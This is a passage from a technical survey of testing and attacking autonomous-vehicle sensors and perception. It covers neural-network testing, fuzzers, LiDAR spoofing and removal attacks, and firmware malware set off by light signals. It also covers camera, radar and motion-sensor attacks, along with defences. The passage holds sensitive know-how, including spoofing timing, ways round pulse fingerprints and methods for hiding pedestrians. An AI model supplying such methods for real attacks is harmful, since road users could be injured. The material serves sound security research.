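Nearly two thirds of the total comes from one network in fog. The count also depends heavily on the allowance, λ. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduces fog errors from 4,448 to 2,801, and errors from single simple changes from 330 to 3. Tian and colleagues inspected the images themselves and judged 130 of the 6,339 reports to be false alarms.

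Retraining Epoch on some of the altered images reduced its error on other altered images from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But Tian and colleagues made the fog and rain with photo-editing filters. All of these results are component-level, because no real or simulated car acted on the steering angles.

### The case against neuron coverage

DeepTest found mixed evidence that coverage is a useful guide for testing. If coverage reflects a network's behavior, it should change with the steering angle. The correlation between the two was 0.78 for Epoch but about −0.1 for the other two networks.

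*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes. Methods that raise coverage usually also search for inputs that fool the network, and that search alone may find the errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the link between coverage and defect detection in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They built 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles, using standard attack methods modified to activate more neurons. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and correlated with finding fewer in 33. In 44 comparisons, it correlated with less natural images.

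In that study, a "defect" was an image that fooled the network after small changes to its pixels. The result is evidence against coverage as a general goal, but a coverage-guided search for failures in bad weather may still be useful. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also found coverage-guided methods weaker than gradient-based ones, but the coverage-guided methods uncovered defects that retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair.

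Newer coverage measures also have problems. One, NLC, scores a set of tests by how widely the neurons' outputs vary, alone and together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests drive a neuron's output to +10 and −10, the output's variance is 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the larger set gets a worse score. NLC's designers proposed skipping any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first and 100 if the ±10 tests do. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%.

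Coverage may still be useful for adding variety. When Pei and colleagues included it in a search on handwritten digits, DeepXplore found fewer differences (776 instead of 871 in one trial), but they were more varied. It is much harder to defend using a coverage figure to decide that a car's vision has been tested enough.

### Altering the live sensor stream

DeepTest altered stored photos. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a tool that can also alter images while the driving system runs. A small program alters each camera frame and passes it on with its original timestamp, and a similar program alters LiDAR data. Camera changes have five levels of severity and LiDAR changes have three.

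Full physical models of weather proved too slow for live use, so the tool uses approximations. For LiDAR in bad weather, a point at distance *d* survives with this probability:

*P*(survives) = e^(−α*d*)

Here α sets the severity. With α = 0.02 per metre (a value chosen for illustration), a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its points and the lorry at 45 metres keeps 41%. A filter that deleted the same share of points everywhere would not reproduce this loss of range. The tool can also limit the corruption to one road user. It finds the 3D boxes of moving objects in the clean data and corrupts only the points inside them.

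### LiDAR changes that obey geometry

In the simplest case, each laser pulse returns one distance, to the first surface it meets. An inserted object must therefore hide whatever is behind it. For each laser direction, the new distance is:

new distance = min(distance in the original scan, distance to the inserted object)

If a tester inserts a van at 25 metres into a LiDAR scan, the van blocks pulses that had reached a building at 60 metres, so the tester has to delete those points on the building. Removing a parked car leaves a gap where the car had blocked the laser, and the tester has to fill it with points on the road and wall that the laser would have reached.

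Moving an object combines both steps and changes its point density. A car that returns 400 points at 20 metres returns roughly 100 at 40 metres, because the laser beams spread apart with distance. Copying all 400 points to the new place would produce a scan that no such sensor would record. An enlarged object likewise needs more points and a longer shadow.

*AdvSim* (2021) applies these rules to real scans. It removes vehicles and fills the gaps using a 3D reconstruction of the background, then inserts vehicles in new positions and deletes the points they would hide. *MultiTest* (2024) tests sensor fusion by inserting objects with similar physical realism, since each object has to appear consistently in the camera image and the LiDAR scan.

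In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) generated more than 50,000 tests for five perception systems by mutating real scans in ways that kept them realistic. The tests exposed potentially dangerous errors with a low rate of false alarms, but did not measure how a car would have driven.

*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) includes a cruder kind of deletion, which removes every point on one side of the car. The paper likens this to a large vehicle blocking the view, but a real lorry beside the car would return plenty of points itself. These scans better resemble a sensor that has stopped detecting anything on one side, so they test for a narrower problem.

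*ATLAS* (2026) deletes LiDAR points more selectively. It follows one object through a recording, predicts the object's next position from its velocity, and removes points around that position in consecutive frames, which tests tracking as well as detection.

### FuzzSense: a wall of points

*FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which separate fuzzers for cameras, LiDAR and traffic could work together. The researchers built a LiDAR fuzzer and tried it on Autoware, an open-source driving stack, in a simulated city. In every frame, the fuzzer adds a cluster of points on an upright plane at a chosen distance from the car. As the oracle, they use a golden run of the same drive without the added points.

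The car drove on safely when the cluster was about 30 metres away and outside the lane. When the cluster was in its path, the car planned to slow down, and when the cluster was close, the car stopped and could not find a way round it.

This was one initial test case, and Roberts and colleagues do not report a bug count. The prototype also stepped through the possible settings without using earlier results to choose the next setting, so it lacked the feedback that makes fuzzing efficient.

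It is debatable whether the car did anything wrong. If the scan shows a wall across the road, stopping is correct, and ignoring the points could kill someone when the wall is real. A difference from the golden run shows that the added points affected the driving, not that the software should have rejected them. There may have been a reason to reject them, though. The fuzzer chooses where to add points without using the real scan, so points that a solid wall would have hidden may have remained in it.

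### FusED: separating fusion errors from other failures

The openpilot version that Rubaiyat and colleagues tested relied mainly on its radar. In *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a fuzzer called FusED to show that a later version had almost the opposite weakness.

Except at very low speed close to another vehicle, that version of openpilot treated the road as empty if the camera's confidence that there was a vehicle ahead was 50% or less, regardless of the radar readings. Above 50%, it looked for a radar reading that matched the camera's estimate. In one simulated drive, a car ahead changed lane, hit another car and blocked the road. The radar measured its distance accurately, but the camera's confidence was 49.9%, and openpilot drove into it.

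FusED varies the types, speeds and lane changes of six other vehicles, along with weather and light. A drive scores higher for a collision, a small safety margin, and many moments when the combined estimate is wrong while at least one sensor is right. An estimate counts as wrong if it is off by more than 4 metres in distance, 1 metre sideways or 2.5 m/s in speed. The third criterion steers the search away from drives in which both sensors fail.

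Because a collision can have causes other than fusion, FusED reruns each one with only the fusion method changed. The replacement is an idealised method that always picks the sensor reading closest to the simulator's ground truth. FusED records a fusion error if the car no longer crashes and discards the case otherwise.

This works only if nothing else changes between the two runs, so Zhong and colleagues made openpilot and the simulator wait for each other at every step. To check this, they repeated 200 drives, and all of them ended the same way as before.

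They tested openpilot's own rule and a common alternative based on a Kalman filter, each on two roads:

| Fusion method | Distinct fusion errors | Avoided by an improved method |
|---|---|---|
| Openpilot's own | 130 | 110 |
| Kalman filter | 52 | 27 |

FusED found 23 to 65% more drives with fusion errors than the better of two simpler searches, depending on the road and the fusion method. The 182 distinct errors are not necessarily separate faults, because two errors count as distinct if the car's speed differed noticeably on even one short stretch of road. The cases that Zhong and colleagues examined closely had three causes: too much reliance on the camera, a mismatch between camera and radar readings, and ignoring a vehicle that was about to cut in.

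The improved method gives radar data more weight and accounts for vehicles moving towards the lane. It was tested only on drives that had already ended in a crash, so nobody knows whether it would cause new crashes. The idealised method shows that the right information was available, but a real car cannot determine which sensor is right.

### From sensor data to whole situations

The same loop can change the traffic, the mission or the vehicle's settings, and the sensor data then changes as a result. AV-Fuzzer (2020) and DriveFuzz (2022) do this for cars. *Too Afraid to Drive* introduced PlanFuzz, which tests the planning stage. RVFuzzer (2019) and PGFuzz (2021) test the control software of robotic vehicles, mainly drones. *IMUFUZZER* (2025) adds noise to these vehicles' motion sensors.

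| Tool | What it changes | Feedback | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | Manoeuvres of nearby vehicles | Safety margin of the ego vehicle | 5 types of safety violation in Apollo |
| DriveFuzz | Route, traffic and weather | Driving quality, such as hard braking | 30 bugs in two driving systems |
| PlanFuzz | Ordinary objects near the car | How close the planner is to giving up a manoeuvre | 9 vulnerabilities in three planners |
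| RVFuzzer | Control settings and wind | Loss of stable control | 89 bugs in two control programs |
| PGFuzz | Commands, settings and surroundings | How close the vehicle is to breaking a safety policy | 156 bugs in three control programs |
| IMUFuzzer | Motion-sensor noise and flight path | How well the vehicle still resists the noise | 23 attacks on one control program |

The numbers in the last column count different things, so a larger number does not mean a better fuzzer or a worse vehicle. AV-Fuzzer's five are types of dangerous outcome, while most of RVFuzzer's 89 are settings that the software should have rejected.

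PlanFuzz looks for overly cautious driving decisions. This requires an unusual oracle, because a car can be right to stop for any obstacle in the road. The tool therefore uses *planning invariants*, conditions under which a new object should not change the car's decision. For example, the car should keep going if a cardboard box lies completely outside the lane.

In one of the nine vulnerabilities, Apollo's planner adds a safety margin to each object and then checks whether the remaining lane is wide enough, so boxes beside the road can make an empty lane count as blocked. Seven of the vulnerabilities can leave the car stopped permanently, one keeps it from reaching its destination, and one causes an emergency stop.

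PGFuzz gets its oracle from written safety policies, which it turns into logical formulas about what must happen and when. This requires someone to have written the policy. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that no general rule describes. Their system uses one language-model agent to read the code and suggest a flaw, a second to write and run a test for it, and a third to compare the test log with the suggested flaw. In effect, it makes a new oracle for each suspected bug. The system found 105 previously unknown flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used control programs, and Liang and colleagues confirmed the flaws by hand.

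In one of these, an operator changes the altitude of a drone's home point during a flight. The drone keeps flying towards its old target, while another part of the software checks its arrival against the new altitude. The drone can then circle indefinitely around a point it has already passed, without a software crash or a collision.

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, fuzzed the timing of a pilot's takeover from a drone's software. If the pilot switched mode within a second of the start of take-off, the switch failed in every run. It failed in 65% of runs at one to five seconds, and never at longer delays. The failures at one to five seconds all occurred while the drone was in one particular flight mode. A drone that completes its mission fails this test, because the pilot told it to stop. The oracle is a decision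 tree that separates failures from successes and from runs in which the intended situation never arose.

### Bugs that an attacker could use

A finding is a bug if the vehicle behaves badly on an input that might occur, but it becomes an attack only if someone can produce that input on purpose. *Too Afraid to Drive* includes only what an attacker can easily control, such as boxes, parked bicycles and the attacker's own car, and excludes weather and buildings.

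By that standard, most of DeepTest's findings are bugs. An attacker can't make the weather foggy, and nobody checked the filtered images against real fog on a road. FusED's collisions also arise without an attacker. A driver could cut in on purpose, but would struggle to get the camera's confidence just below 50%. AV-Fuzzer's simulated situations would also be hard to recreate on purpose, since copying one could require several drivers to time their manoeuvres precisely.

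Producing FuzzSense's points on a real car would require a laser that injects them into the sensor while the car is moving. The experiment changed data inside a simulation and used no sensor hardware, so it did not test whether this is possible.

PlanFuzz's inputs are the easiest to produce on a road because they need no electronics and no access to the car, though finding them required the planner's source code. *Too Afraid to Drive* checked three of the cases in simulation and with sensor recordings from real vehicles. These checks support the claim that Apollo and Autoware had these weaknesses, but they don't show whether a commercial robotaxi would stop for the same boxes.

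Many of the bugs that RVFuzzer and PGFuzz found depend on settings or commands, so an attacker would first have to reach the vehicle's control link. An operator could also trigger them by mistake. Chambers and colleagues confirmed their results on real drones outdoors, but the problems they confirmed are mostly a hazard for honest pilots.

In *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation*, Wang, Tok and colleagues (2020) show why an attacker's inputs have to be plausible. They first fed a cleaning robot's control program random distances from an ordinary fuzzer. The program rejected these because real distances do not jump from 5 centimetres to 241 and back. The researchers then supplied distances that rose smoothly, as if the obstacle ahead were moving away, and the robot ran into it. Attacks of this sort succeeded in up to 93.3% of trials. The researchers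 used a real robot but injected the false distances through its software, which an attacker would first have to break into.

IMUFuzzer comes closest to covering every step from finding an attack to carrying it out. It tests only noise that could realistically appear in a motion sensor, and it varies the flight path because the same noise may be harmless in level flight but serious in a turn. *IMUFUZZER* reports physical experiments showing that the attacks found in simulation were feasible. Those attacks were on drone software, however, and may be less serious for a car, which stays on the ground if it briefly loses its motion sensor.

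## Experiments that inject signals into real sensors

To put FuzzSense's wall of points into a real car's LiDAR, an attacker needs a laser, a way to aim it and very precise timing. In 2015, researchers could do something similar from a metre away. Ten years later, a team removed a pedestrian from the LiDAR data of a car travelling at 60 km/h.

### How a delay becomes a distance

Laser spoofing changes the delay from which a LiDAR calculates distance:

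distance = speed of light × delay / 2

Each nanosecond (a billionth of a second) of delay adds 15 centimetres to the measured distance, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes a surface appear 15 metres farther away.

The echo from a lorry 45 metres ahead arrives 300 ns after the LiDAR fires. If a strong pulse from an attacker's laser arrives 133 ns after firing, the LiDAR can record a surface at 20 metres instead. An attacker who does this for hundreds of neighbouring beams creates a phantom object.

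The simplest method is to detect the LiDAR's pulse and send a pulse back. If the attacker's equipment is on the back of the lorry, the LiDAR's pulse takes 150 ns to reach it and the attack pulse takes another 150 ns to return, so the false point cannot appear closer than the lorry. For a phantom at 20 metres, the attack pulse has to leave the lorry 17 ns *before* the LiDAR fires. The attacker therefore has to predict the next firing from the LiDAR's regular scan pattern, a step researchers call synchronisation.

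The same timing can remove a real object. Many LiDARs discard points closer than a minimum distance because measurements there are unreliable. In 2023, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues moved an object's points inside that distance, so the LiDAR discarded them and the object vanished from the point cloud.

High-frequency removal is a cruder way to remove an object. The attacker floods the LiDAR with pulses at a faster rate than its own. For each beam that should have hit the pedestrian, the sensor then detects an attack pulse at an arbitrary moment, so the pedestrian's points scatter to random distances or disappear. The attacker doesn't need to predict the scan pattern.

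### From ten false points to six thousand

The number of points that an attacker could inject grew quickly:

| Year | Researchers | False points | Longest distance tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Petit and colleagues | At least 200, none closer than the attacker | 1 m |
| 2017 | Shin and colleagues | 10 | 5 m |
| 2019 | Cao, Zhou and colleagues | 60 | Not given |
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues | 200 | 5 m |
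| 2023 | Jin and colleagues | 4,200 | 15 m |
| 2023 | Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues | More than 6,000 | 10 m |

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, reproduced the 2017 attack on a Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR with 16 laser beams, and fed the results to the neural network in Baidu's Apollo. None of the patterns of false points they tried produced a false obstacle. Their laser could cover only 8 degrees horizontally, a strip about 70 centimetres wide at 5 metres.

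They then used optimisation to choose where to place the points, with full knowledge of the neural network. Ordinary optimisation produced a phantom obstacle in front of the car 30% of the time. Adding a broad search for good starting positions raised the rate to about 75%. The sensor was real, but the driving took place in Apollo's simulator, where one phantom made a moving car brake suddenly and another kept a car waiting at a junction after the light had changed.

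The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) no longer required knowledge of the network's internals. It injected 200 points, still far fewer than the roughly 2,000 that a real car returns at close range.

Software can check for occlusion and reject a sparse phantom car if most beams pass through it.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) describe equipment that weakens this defence. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car in front of a VLP-16. Each point landed within about 10 centimetres of its intended place in a frame and shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames, which corresponds to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 ns. They warn that a defence may fail if it relies on spoofers being unable to produce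 a realistic object. A dense phantom also replaces many of the echoes from the road behind it, which leaves less evidence that beams passed through it.

### What newer LiDARs change

The VLP-16 dates from 2016 and fires in a predictable order, and nearly all the earlier injection experiments used it. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues studied nine LiDARs and reported point-injection results for seven:

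| LiDAR | Feature that hinders spoofing | False points | Can the attacker choose the shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two beams at once | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
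| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | No |

The VLP-32c fires beams in pairs, and the attack laser is too wide to send a false return for only one beam of a pair. False points therefore appear in pairs at equal distances.

Randomising the LiDAR's firing times scatters injected points but does not block them. If the timing varies by up to 20 ns either way, a point aimed at 20 metres lands anywhere between 17 and 23 metres. The Horizon accepted more injected points than any other sensor, but they formed a cloud of noise. How well the feature works depends on how much the timing varies.

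A LiDAR with a *pulse fingerprint* appears to fire two pulses with a varying gap between them and accept only echoes with the same gap. In 2017, Shin and colleagues suggested randomising pulses, narrowing the receiving angle and using several LiDARs with overlapping views, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). Manufacturers later adopted random timing and fingerprints mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other.

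These features protect well against attacks that inject phantom objects of a chosen shape, but less well against attacks that hide real objects, because noise alone can hide an object. The high-frequency removal attack scattered more than 5,000 points over an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

Fingerprints did hold up against the first version of this attack, which removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinting LiDARs. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, then found a way round them. A flood of pulses can match the required gap by chance. In their model the probability is:

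*P* = min(1, tolerance / spacing between attack pulses)

Here the tolerance is the error that the LiDAR accepts in the gap. One measurement in ten goes wrong if the attack pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, and every measurement goes wrong if they are closer together than the tolerance.

A laser that pulses this fast overheats and loses power, so the team fired only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. On a stationary bench, this adaptive attack removed all the points in a 20-degree sector from the Hesai AT128 LiDAR and 96% from the Hesai XT32. In a 60-degree sector, it removed 90% from the AT128 and 38% from the XT32.

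A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would need more pulses. That means either more laser power, which can endanger people's eyes, or weaker pulses with a shorter range.

### From the bench to a moving car

A bench test shows that a sensor accepts false light. It does not test whether enough light reaches the sensor from far away, whether the effect lasts long enough to change how the vehicle drives, or whether an attacker can keep a beam on a small sensor as the vehicle approaches. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target.

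*Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that the attacker's and victim's vehicles travelled at similar speeds in Jin and colleagues' 2023 PLA-LiDAR experiments. Although both vehicles were moving, the laser therefore hardly moved relative to its target. According to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, the fastest approach in a published physical test before 2025 was about 5 km/h.

The researchers aimed the attack by tracking the light that a LiDAR has to emit. An ordinary camera could not detect the sensor at 10 metres, but an infrared camera picked up its laser, and a motor kept the attack beam pointed at it. The equipment cost about $2,300, not counting laboratory instruments and a laptop worth several times as much.

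For the high-speed tests, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane, with the attacker's equipment 10 metres away. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the equipment. The table shows both the attack's success rate at 60 km/h and how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
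|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Horizon experiment, the detector nearly always found the pedestrian at 20 to 40 metres without the attack and almost never with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, and half a second of processing adds another 8, so a car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres would not stop in time. Hiding the pedestrian from the start also prevents the tracker from getting the run of detections it needs to begin a track.

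The 100% success rate at long range makes the AT128 result look much stronger than it is. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop in success to their receiver, which failed to pick up the LiDAR's light in some scans, but the detector was so poor at close range that it is hard to tell how much effect the attack had there.

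They also injected a phantom wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall had about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away and about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. That test used the older VLP-32c because the method relies on predictable timing.

The last experiment used a small self-driving vehicle with a VLP-32c and Autoware. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under high-frequency removal it drove into the inflatable car at about 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a phantom wall and remained stationary for as long as the attack lasted.

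Few LiDAR studies report system-level results like these on a real vehicle. But the car drove itself only in low-speed runs with an old LiDAR, and a human drove in the 60 km/h tests with newer LiDARs. The site was also flat and straight, and the team knew the LiDAR's height in advance.

### Noticing the flood and recovering from it

High-frequency removal is hard to prevent but should be easy to notice, because it replaces part of the scene with random points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest measuring that randomness and slowing the car when it rises. *From Lab to Road*, their follow-up (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), covers both the attack and its detection. Slowing down is safer than driving into a hidden pedestrian, but it doesn't stop an attacker who only wants to block a road.

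Recovering the lost scene is harder because, once the LiDAR has reduced its measurements to points, the false points look statistically like real ones and little of the original shape remains. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore works with the full record of light that the receiver measured over time, before the LiDAR reduces it to points. That record may still contain a real echo even when the LiDAR would have reported a stronger false one.

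### ATLAS: do better detectors resist better?

Testing every detector against a real laser is impractical, so Zhang, Panse and colleagues built the *ATLAS* benchmark, which simulates these attacks on recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. They tested nine detectors on more than 460,000 point clouds. To simulate injection, they copied the points of real vehicles, placed them 15 to 20 metres ahead and deleted any points the phantom vehicle would have hidden. To simulate removal, they deleted points in a sector around a real vehicle, using the removal rates measured on the AT128.

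The table shows four of the nine. The clean score is a standard measure of accuracy without an attack, and the injection column gives results for a stationary phantom of 500 to 1,000 points.

| Detector | LiDAR frames used | Clean score | Injection succeeds | Removal succeeds, 20° sector | Removal succeeds, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
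| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Detectors that scored higher on clean data were less affected by missing points but more likely to report phantom vehicles. For most detectors, at least a fifth of these phantoms had a confidence above 0.7, so a simple confidence threshold would not remove them all.

Using many frames helped less than one might expect. In one removal test on a four-frame version of CenterPoint, the attack succeeded about 47% of the time when only the newest frame was corrupted, and about 15% of the time when only the other three were. The detector relied mainly on the newest frame, which helps it recover after an attack but leaves it vulnerable when one starts.

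The proposed reason for the weakness against phantoms is a common training method. Developers paste objects from one scan into another to give the network more examples, often without deleting the points those objects would hide. A network trained this way learns to treat pasted objects as real. To investigate, the team gave one detector a memory of which spaces had been occupied. Removal attacks then succeeded less often in all six settings, but injection attacks succeeded more often in five. The result fits the training explanation but supports it only indirectly, because the experiment changed the detector's memory and left the pasted objects in its training data.

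The removal percentages cover only frames in which the simulated attack fired, so an attacker whose equipment sometimes fails would do worse. The chance of firing comes from the AT128 success rates on the road, which also include pedestrians that the detector would have missed anyway. A removal counts as successful if no predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, so a box half a metre off could count as a removal and still make the car brake.

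### Malware that waits for a light signal

An attacker who has tampered with a LiDAR doesn't need to keep a laser aimed at it during the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic (2026), in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, put dormant malware into the firmware of an Ouster OS1-128. When someone shone a coded light signal into the surroundings, the malware detected it and began to alter the point cloud before sending it to the driving software.

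Because the signal carries only a key, it can be brief and can arrive by way of a wall or ceiling. The malware responded at 300 feet (about 90 metres) outdoors, across several floors inside a building, and on a car passing at about 35 mph (56 km/h). Hallyburton and Pajic report that the trigger eventually worked in every condition they sampled, but they give no success rate per attempt.

They then tried three effects on a tactical autonomous vehicle with an unmodified production driving stack, from about 100 feet away:

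- The LiDAR stopped sending data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.
- Phantom people appeared in its path, and it swerved and finally abandoned its mission.
- The points from a traffic barrel vanished, and the vehicle hit the barrel.

Each effect was a single demonstration. The vehicle's cameras were working normally throughout, but they did not prevent the collision.

A separate detector also reported the phantom people in 77% of 8,006 frames in the longer of two recordings. Their points were about as dense as those of real pedestrians nearby, so a density check would not have detected them. Random timing and fingerprints do not help either, because the malware changes the data after the LiDAR has accepted its echoes.

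Getting the malware into the sensor is the difficult step for an attacker. Ouster's engineers helped the researchers modify the firmware in a closed test environment, so the experiment does not show a weakness in the LiDARs the company sells. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that an attacker could install the malware through a supplier or a maintenance channel. A digital signature would not stop code that a compromised supplier inserted before signing. Their preferred defences are secure start-up, independent audits and a way for the car to verify which code its sensor is running.

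Sunlight occasionally triggered the malware by accident in the outdoor tests. An infected fleet might therefore misbehave before the attacker intended, which would be dangerous but could also lead to the malware's discovery.

### Other ways to mislead a LiDAR

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out its own position by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduced a score for how vulnerable this matching is to false points and used it to choose where to attack. This attack was the first to spoof a LiDAR-equipped robot's position over a long journey in the real world.

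Such attacks often fail in streets full of distinctive shapes, because the real points still give the right match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) varied the false points over time to mislead the matching even there. The paper's defence compares the LiDAR's estimate of movement with one from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot reach. It detected the attacks and reduced the resulting position error. An attacker might still avoid detection by keeping the shifts small enough to look like ordinary inertial drift.

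LiDAR's electronic circuits also respond to radio-frequency interference. Jin, Jiang and colleagues showed in *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) that this interference can disturb the receiver, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam. *ATLAS* reports that they injected 16,000 points. Defences that look for suspicious laser light would miss the interference, though they might notice its effect on the point cloud.

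### Light against cameras

Attacks on cameras exploit how they collect light, because a camera emits no pulse for an attacker to imitate. Above a certain brightness, a pixel's output stays at its maximum, and any detail in that part of the picture is lost. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, calls this saturation.

High-dynamic-range imaging reduces the loss of detail from bright light by combining exposures of different lengths. A bright lamp may wash out the long exposure while the short one still shows the car beside it. This works best with a steady light. A pulsed light can fall within one exposure and miss another, so the camera has to merge two images that don't match.

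Many cameras also read an image row by row, which is called a rolling shutter. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read all its rows and a lamp flickers 200 times a second, the lamp goes through four cycles during the readout, so the image contains four bright and four dark bands. A person sees steady light because the flicker is too fast to notice.

In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used LEDs in this way to put misleading stripes on the camera's image of a traffic sign. The stripes have to stay in roughly the same place on the sign from frame to frame, or the software's output will keep changing. This is harder when the car is moving, because the sign grows and shifts in the image. A camera that exposes all its rows at once would not produce the stripes, so changing the camera hardware prevents this attack,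 though it would not prevent one that uses a printed patch.

Some car cameras lack an infrared filter, so an attacker can also change what they record by shining an infrared laser on a sign, which still looks normal to the driver.

Lasers aimed at a camera can also create misleading patterns. According to *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), early versions of these attacks were difficult to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment. The paper proposes a defence that runs while the car drives.

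Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that the flashing lights of an emergency vehicle can have a similar effect without an attacker. The lights made detectors' confidence scores for a car fluctuate widely, sometimes falling below a reasonable detection threshold. Their software fix improved detection by 0.21 across three detectors and reduced the fluctuation by 0.19.

### Radar, satellite positioning and sound

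The arithmetic of radar spoofing is the same as for LiDAR spoofing, except that the radar measures a difference in frequency instead of a delay. Suppose a radar's frequency rises by 10 MHz every microsecond. The echo from the lorry at 45 metres takes 0.3 microseconds to return, so its frequency is 3 MHz below that of the outgoing wave. A false echo with a difference of 4 MHz would make the lorry appear to be 60 metres away.

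Miura and colleagues presented a low-cost distance-spoofing attack on this kind of radar in 2019. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues cite it as one reason why adding radar to a LiDAR is not a complete defence. Varying the radar's sweep unpredictably should make a convincing false echo harder to produce, as random timing does for LiDAR.

Xu and colleagues consider spoofing of satellite positioning more mature than spoofing of other sensors. Sound can mislead accelerometers and gyroscopes by making their moving parts vibrate, as in the attack that blurs a stabilised camera's picture.

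A fast vibration ought to average out to nothing, but it can turn into a slow false movement when the sensor converts it into digital samples. Xiao and colleagues give the rule for this effect, which engineers call aliasing:

false frequency = |sound frequency − *k* × sampling rate|

Here *k* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. If a sensor takes 1,000 samples a second and vibrates 5,001 times a second, the samples trace a slow wave that repeats once a second. At 5,000 vibrations a second, every sample falls on the same point of the wave, and the sensor reports a constant acceleration. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² puts the estimated position 5 metres off after ten seconds.

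### Recovering control after an attack

*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) shows that attacks on positioning and motion sensors can make a drone break its flight limits even when it has a recovery system. In one experiment, a drone was circling at a height of 30 metres and was required to stay above 25. An attack on its gyroscope sent it into a dive. An existing recovery method prevented a crash but then kept the drone at 15 metres, where it could have hit something. In another experiment, with false satellite signals, the same method let the drone leave its permitted area.

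SpecGuard tries to keep the vehicle both airborne and within its mission's rules. When it detects an attack, it reconstructs a more plausible estimate of the vehicle's state from the vehicle's recent history, and a neural network takes over the controls. Dash and colleagues trained the network in simulation with a reward that depends on *how well* the vehicle follows each rule, so it learns to turn away before reaching an obstacle or a boundary.

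Under attack, SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92% of cases and avoided breaking any rule in 87.5%. Its recovery rate was about twice that of five earlier methods. On real vehicles, it recovered in more than 90% of cases and added up to 15% to the computing load.

Those figures apply to drones and small ground robots with one sensor under attack at a time. Dash and colleagues left out projected images and the spoofing of LiDAR and radar. Reconstructing a vehicle's own motion from its recent history is also much easier than reconstructing the road ahead. A car's speed half a second ago is a good guide to its speed now, but it can't be used to infer the presence of a pedestrian whom the LiDAR never detected.

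## Printed patterns and placed objects that deceive perception

A sticker on a stop sign needs no power supply or aiming. The attacker's main problem is that the printed pattern cannot change, while an approaching car's camera captures it from a new distance and angle in every frame.

### One pattern for many views

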